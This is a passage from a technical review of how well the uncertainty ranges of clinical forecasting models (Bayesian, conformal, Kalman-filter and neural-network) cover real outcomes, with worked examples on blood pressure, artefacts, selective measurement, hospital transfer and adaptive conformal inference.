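A range can also omit a whole source of variation. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard, 2026) predicted the length of stay for 61,538 admissions to 3,793 American hospitals. Its model combined decision trees with adjustments for each hospital and region. The paper compared three kinds of 95% interval, including a hybrid that scales conformal margins by the Bayesian standard deviation.

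| Interval | Coverage | Average width (days) | Coverage in the most uncertain fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 14.1% | 0.75 | Below 16% |
| Conformal, same width for everyone | 95.0% | 16.32 | 81.7% |
| Hybrid | 94.3% | 15.99 | 90.9% |

The Bayesian standard deviation averaged 0.19 days, while the typical prediction error was about 6 days. A standard deviation that small can't include the ordinary differences between patients. The intervals seem to describe uncertainty about the *average* stay of similar patients, which is much easier to estimate than one patient's stay.

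Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that even well-calibrated Bayesian uncertainty needs a conformal correction, but their Bayesian standard deviation was some 30 times too small, so it wasn't well calibrated. A Bayesian interval that included patient-level noise might have done far better. The coverage they report for the Bayesian intervals is also inconsistent, because 38 to 41% in each of the four regions can't average to 14.1%.

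The hybrid does achieve its coverage, but its intervals are 16 days wide, even though half of all stays last between two and six days. The study makes one prediction per admission, so it tests neither a Kalman filter nor a time-series forecast. It also split the data by length of stay rather than by hospital, so it doesn't show how well the intervals would work in a new hospital.

Networks that use dropout but have no output for noise have the same flaw. In *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) used dropout to forecast white-blood-cell counts in intensive-care patients, and the resulting 90% ranges covered 46% of outcomes.

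### When the approximation spoils the range

Nonlinear filters can also give wrong ranges because they only approximate how uncertainty passes through the model's equations. An extended Kalman filter uses the model's slope at the mean. Suppose a quantity equals $x^2$, and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope at 0 is zero, so the filter calculates a standard deviation of zero for the quantity, when the correct figure is about 1.4. The error can then grow, because understating the state's uncertainty makes the gain too small, and the filter gives too little weight to the readings that could correct it.

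Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tested the filters' stated ranges on the Lorenz system, a simplified, chaotic model of air circulation. A neural network replaced the system's equations, and the filters received noisy readings of one of the three variables about once per cycle. The 95% regions for the next state contained it 5.9% of the time with linearisation, 50.5% with the original unscented method, and 98.5% with Kuang and Lin's method. Their method calculates the mean and covariance exactly through each layer of the network, treating the result as Gaussian before the next layer.

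Another repair, *covariance recalibration*, recalculates the covariance around the new estimate after each update. On a second simulated system, this raised the unscented filter's coverage from 82% to 93% and the linearised filter's from 28% to 68%. But when the filters' estimates were used to steer an unstable system, recalibration raised the linearised filter's control cost about sevenfold.

None of these tests is clinical. Kuang and Lin also chose a hard problem, since other studies of the Lorenz system take readings at least 100 times as often. The closest clinical parallel would be a strongly nonlinear model of the body updated with a blood test only once or twice a day.

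### Artefacts and heavy tails

A filter that assumes Gaussian errors has to accept a reading of 50 mmHg almost fully, even if its forecast was 72. Assuming Student-t errors instead is equivalent to giving each reading its own randomly drawn error variance. A reading far from the forecast probably has a large error variance, so the filter gives it less weight.

In the table, the predicted pressure has mean 72 and variance 20, as before. The Student-t errors have a scale of 3 mmHg and four degrees of freedom, which makes large errors fairly common.

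| Reading (mmHg) | Estimate with Gaussian errors | Estimate with Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 67.9, standard deviation 2.5 | 68.3, standard deviation 2.9 |
| 50 | 56.8, standard deviation 2.5 | 66.5, standard deviation 5.1 |

The ordinary reading has nearly the same effect under both assumptions. The surprising reading raises the Student-t filter's standard deviation above 4.5, its value before the reading.

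The drawback is that the Student-t filter responds more slowly to a real collapse. If the patient is bleeding and the true pressure is 50 mmHg, its estimate is off by more than 16 mmHg. The filter also assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next, but a kinked line can give false low readings for an hour. After several of them, the filter's estimate will fall toward the false value. A switching model that includes a kinked line as one of its possible states should handle this better.

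A Student-t output helps a network fit outcomes that contain outliers, but it does not protect against false input values. If researchers removed artefacts from the training data, the network had no chance to learn how to handle them.

Some artefacts make the data look more precise than they are. An automatic cuff measures blood pressure every few minutes, but the monitor may keep resending the last value until the next measurement. Jia (2026), in *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag*, examined 1.29 million cuff records, one every two seconds, from 455 operations. Almost 99% were repeats, and each real measurement appeared about 92 times. A filter that treated the repeats as independent readings would underestimate the standard deviation of the measurement error as 0.3 mmHg instead of 3 mmHg.

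The repeated values would also make a conformal margin too narrow. If the forecast is the last value, almost 99% of its errors are 0.5 mmHg or less, so the 95% margin is at most 0.5 mmHg. Measured coverage is high, but the range misses nearly every real change. Jia's software counts a measurement as new only when at least one of the three pressures changes by more than 0.5 mmHg without a long gap in the signal. It calibrates its pressure bounds on those measurements.

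### Readings ordered because a patient looks ill

A Kalman filter widens its range when a reading is missing, but it doesn't use the gap as evidence about the patient. On a ward, a long gap often means the nurses saw nothing to worry about, so the range grows too wide. An unscheduled reading often means someone was worried, so the range is likely to be too narrow. A network can learn these patterns if timing is an input, but they reflect the habits of the hospital that supplied its data.

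Selective measurement also distorts coverage figures. Suppose patients are deteriorating in 5% of hours, and a model's ranges contain the true value in 60% of those hours and 95% of calm ones. Coverage over all hours is 93%. If staff take a reading in every hour of deterioration but only a quarter of calm hours, recorded coverage is 89%. Another ward with identical patients and hourly readings would record 93%.

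One repair is to calibrate separately according to which measurements staff took. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on predictions of death in hospital. The method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (survival, death or both), which should contain the true one 90% of the time. It picks a measurement whose availability varies widely between hospitals, then sets one threshold for patients with that measurement and another for patients without it.

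Across six combinations of dataset and model, this reduced the larger of the two groups' coverage errors by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. But grouping patients by predicted risk did better in five of the six, so whether a measurement is present may matter less than how ill the patient is.

### Treatment that the model doesn't know about

Suppose a nurse raises the dose of a drug, which lifts a patient's pressure by 10 mmHg within the hour, and the filter has no record of the dose change. If the filter's settings are otherwise correct and its 95% range is ±8.2 mmHg, the next reading has only a 33% chance of falling inside that range. Coverage recovers to 76% for the second reading and 90% for the third as the filter adjusts. If such a change happens once every 20 readings, coverage over all 20 is still about 91%, close enough to 95% that few people would worry.

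If the hospital records doses, the filter can include them through the input $u_t$. The drug's effect varies between patients, so the range should also widen. When a dose change $u$ moves the pressure by $gu$, and $g$ has variance $\sigma_g^2$, the forecast variance rises by $u^2\sigma_g^2$. If no record exists, a cruder remedy is to inflate $Q$ around the time of a suspected change.

A network's forecasts also depend on how staff treated the patients in its training data. If the unit later raises its target pressure from 65 to 75 mmHg, the same history will lead to higher pressures, and the old ranges will be too low.

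Acting on a forecast can cause a similar problem. If a warning leads a nurse to prevent a fall in blood pressure, the warning counts as an error. Recalibrating on such outcomes would treat useful warnings as false alarms. One partial safeguard is to record when staff acted on a forecast and analyse those cases separately.

### Moving to a new hospital

The clearest before-and-after figures for models moved to new data concern diagnoses and deaths. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved classifiers for chronic kidney disease from a small public dataset to MIMIC hospital records. Their conformal sets had a coverage target of 90%, but actual coverage fell from 97% to between 22 and 25%. One classifier still gave a single answer for every patient, and it was wrong for about three-quarters of them.

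The drop isn't always so severe. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) predicted deaths from sepsis using gene activity, holding out each of four patient groups in turn. A model based on groups of related genes averaged 91% coverage against a 90% target. Models that used individual genes fell well short, although they ranked patients comparably well. Calibrating on outcomes from the held-out patients brought coverage close to 90% for all the models, so a hospital may be able to keep a model and replace only its error margins.

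Good average coverage across hospitals doesn't guarantee good coverage at each one. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the pooled data meet a 90% target exactly. You et al. found that such cancellation matters in practice. For logistic regression, separate thresholds reduced the coverage error by 1.9 percentage points in pooled data from American hospitals, but by only about 0.5 points within individual hospitals. For one tree-based model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died.

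When the new hospital has no outcomes to calibrate on yet, *weighting* can help by counting each calibration patient more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less common that kind of patient is in the new hospital. In the earlier example, 10% of forecasts concerned unstable patients, and a margin of 16.5 mmHg gave 90% coverage overall. If that share is 40% in the new hospital, the same margin covers only 80%. Weighting the unstable cases by 4 and the stable ones by two-thirds raises the margin to about 23.6 mmHg and restores 90% coverage.

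Weighting corrects the mix of patients, but it assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes in both places, a limitation Gibbs and Candès (2021) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Different monitors or treatment rules would break that assumption, and then only data on local outcomes could repair the ranges.

Jia's study comes closest to testing ranges for vital signs under this kind of shift. It combined weighting with adjustments for age and for the type of blood-pressure measurement, and produced safety bounds for the next 30 seconds of brain activity and mean arterial pressure. In 525 new operations, the bounds failed at most 4.4% of the time under any of 70 combinations of conditions, within the 5% limit. But all of these operations took place at the Seoul hospital that supplied the training data.

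### Updating the ranges as outcomes arrive

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, keeps adjusting the width of the ranges during use. It works with a network or a Kalman filter. Let $\alpha$ be the intended miss rate, which is 0.05 for 95% ranges. The method sets each margin using a working rate $\alpha_t$, which it changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

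Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it did not. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider range. With $\gamma=0.005$, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

The method has a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. After $T$ forecasts, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

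$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

This guarantees very little for one patient. A forecast every five minutes gives 288 forecasts in a day, and the formula still allows a gap of 66 percentage points after that many. Lowering the bound to five points takes about 13 days, which is longer than most intensive-care stays.

The ranges can widen too slowly when a patient suddenly deteriorates. If the patient's pressure drops so fast that every forecast is wrong by more than any error in the calibration data, $\alpha_t$ takes 11 misses in a row, or 55 minutes, to fall from 0.05 to below zero, where the range becomes infinitely wide. For forecasts an hour ahead, that widened range applies to a reading another hour later. If the drop follows 17 hours without a miss, the ranges have narrowed because $\alpha_t$ has risen to about 0.10, and $\alpha_t$ then takes 22 misses to fall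 below zero.

A larger step makes the range react faster but erratically. With $\gamma=0.05$, two misses are enough to make the range infinite for about an hour and a half. Those infinite ranges are useless, but they count as hits and so help to meet the long-run target.

Later methods try to shorten the delay. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, adjust the step size over time and prove guarantees for shorter periods. They tested their method on stock prices and COVID-19 case counts. Li, Koa and Huang (2026), in *SPACE*, use statistical tests to decide how far back the past errors still resemble the current ones, and calibrate only on errors from that period. They tested their method on energy, finance, weather and traffic data. Neither paper shows that its method reacts quickly enough for a patient in crisis.

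Lin and colleagues tested this kind of updating on forecasts of white-blood-cell counts for 100 patients in MIMIC. They aimed for 90% coverage and measured it over the last 20 time steps. One of their methods applies almost the same update rule to each patient's own misses. Another compares the size of a patient's past errors with other patients' errors and widens the range for patients whose forecasts have been poor.

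| Method | Average coverage | Coverage for the least-covered tenth of patients | Average width ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.1% | 62.2% | 1.96 |
| Updating after each miss | 91.2% | 80.7% | 2.38 |
| Comparing past errors between patients | 91.3% | 71.6% | 1.99 |

If every range had an independent 90% chance of containing the true value, the least-covered tenth of patients would still average only about 77% coverage over 20 forecasts, by chance alone. Split conformal prediction fell 15 points short of that 77%. Updating after each miss exceeded it, but partly by giving some patients infinitely wide ranges. These are counted in the width column as twice the widest finite range. Comparing errors between patients closed more than half of the 15-point gap, with almost no increase in width and no infinite ranges.
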